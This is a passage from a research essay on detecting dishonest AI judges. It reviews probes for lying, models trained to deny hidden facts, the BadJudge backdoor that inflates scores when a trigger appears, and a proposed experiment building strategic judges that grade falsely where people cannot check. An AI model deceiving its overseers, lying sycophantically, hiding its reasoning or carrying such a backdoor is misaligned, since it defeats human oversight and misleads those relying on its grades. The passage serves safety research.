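Later results on probes are also mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes could generalise reasonably well with limited supervision. But *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on simple facts reversed true and false for negated statements in some early layers of the network, though not in the middle layers. The faulty probes were nearly perfect on the kind of statement they had been trained on, so ordinary validation would have missed the problem.

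*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on several kinds of true and false statement worked well on one another's data but failed to detect sycophantic lying, where a model goes along with what the user believes. This is the most worrying result for anyone looking for a human simulator. The probes detected sycophantic lying better in models that hadn't yet been trained as chat assistants, so chat training may make this kind of dishonesty harder to find.

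### Can a probe catch a model trained to lie?

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compares lie detectors on models told to lie and models trained to lie. The paper's own method is to ask the model "did you lie?" and read its internal activity as it answers yes or no. Another probe reads the activity during the original answer. A third detector checks the model's replies to 50 unrelated questions for patterns that suggest lying. In a fourth, a separate AI judge reads the model's written reasoning.

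Cooney and colleagues first had to make sure that the trained models were really lying. A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might have learned to repeat the sentence automatically. They found little evidence that most existing models trained for such tests believed the opposite of what they said, so they trained 13 new models that mention the hidden fact in their reasoning and deny it in their answers. One set of models believes that the user is female. When asked to translate a sentence into French, these models use feminine word endings, but they deny knowing the user's gender.

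The table gives each detector's balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing. The figures for models told to lie come from the same base models.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the original answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| AI judge reading the reasoning | Not part of this comparison | 0.82 |

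The last figure is inflated because Cooney and colleagues kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed what the model was doing. A strategic judge might not write down its real reasons, and the AI judge that reads the reasoning also has to be honest.

A balanced accuracy of 0.65 is of limited use when lies are rare. A detector could reach it by catching 31% of lies and wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers. If 10 of a judge's 1,000 grades were lies, this detector would catch about three of them and wrongly flag about ten honest grades. Those flags might help a developer decide which grades to recheck, but they are far from enough to declare the judge honest. Cooney and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about current detectors.

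They are more hopeful about the future because all four detectors worked better on more capable models, but that result covers only models that had been told to lie. None of the models they trained was a judge. The closest was one that gives uncritical praise to users who seem to be Anthropic researchers and balanced feedback to everyone else.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) looks in judges' internal activity for a pattern that accompanies biased scores. Finding one could help correct bias, but it wouldn't show that the judge knew the right grade, because an honest judge can be biased too.

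Since the tests fail in different ways, a developer would want to use several of them. The table shows what each one could tell apart if it worked as intended.

| Test | Honest judge or human simulator? | Honest judge or strategic judge? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who know more | Yes, if the simulator copies non-experts | Only if the judge thinks the case is uncheckable | A judge can simulate experts |
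| Results nobody knows yet | Yes, where the results surprise experts | Rarely, because the judge expects a check | An honest judge may know no more than the experts |
| Formal proof | Yes, where experts had misjudged the result | Only if the judge doesn't expect a proof | Most safety claims aren't theorems |
| Expensive random audits | Yes, if the method doesn't rely on opinion | Yes, if the judge can't tell which cases people could settle | Some cases can't be settled at any price |
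| Consistency | Rarely | Only if the judge is careless | False grades can be consistent |
| Disagreement between judges | Rarely | Yes, if the other judge is able and has different aims | Judges share mistakes |
| Debate | Yes, if the opponent can explain what people missed | Yes, if the opponent wants to expose the lie | True statements can still be selective |
| Probes | Unproven | Sometimes | A probe may track something other than the truth |

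### Building dishonest judges on purpose

The best way to find out which of these tests work would be to try them on judges known to be strategic. The nearest published example seems to be *BadJudge*, a security study in which Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted a hidden trigger in judges' training data. When the trigger appeared in an attacker's work, the judge inflated its score. Tampering with 1% of the training data tripled the attacker's scores. With 10%, judges meant to detect toxic prompts passed them as harmless 89% of the time. The researchers suggest merging the judge with other models as a promising way to remove the trigger.

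A judge that responds to a trigger partly resembles a strategic one, because a validation set without the trigger couldn't reveal what the judge does when it appears. But it reacts to a fixed signal, so it doesn't have to work out whether people can check a grade, or even know the correct grade. Gupta and colleagues told ordinary judges about the consequences of their grades but didn't train any to be strategic. No published study appears to have built a judge that grades accurately where people can check and falsely where they can't, then challenged a separate team to find it.

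Such an experiment looks feasible. Researchers could use mathematics problems as the checkable cases, and long scientific arguments with expert-marked flaws as the cases the judge believes are uncheckable. They would know the correct grades for both but give the testing team only the mathematics answers. They could then reward the judge for passing work from one developer and penalise false passes only on the mathematics.

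The test would also need honest judges, and human simulators trained on the grades of non-experts. With three strategic judges, three honest ones and three human simulators, a team that labelled all nine at random would get about three right on average. If the team did no better than chance with a validation set but much better with audits or probes, developers would know to spend their money on audits or probes. Including honest judges would matter as much as including dishonest ones, because the team in the sandbagging contest often accused honest models.

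The researchers would have to confirm that the strategic judge still knew the right grades. They could do this by telling it that a specialist was about to settle a particular scientific argument. If it then gave the correct grade, but went back to the false one when told that nobody could check, this would show that it knew the correct grade and was adjusting its answer to the risk of being checked.

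How the judge learned to lie would also affect what the experiment could show. Cooney and colleagues warn that their models may resemble models following instructions, because they learned from examples written by a model told to lie. Rewarding a judge for false grades that go unnoticed would be closer to how strategic grading might arise by accident. It would also be harder to control, since the judge might instead become too lenient on everything, which an ordinary validation set would catch.
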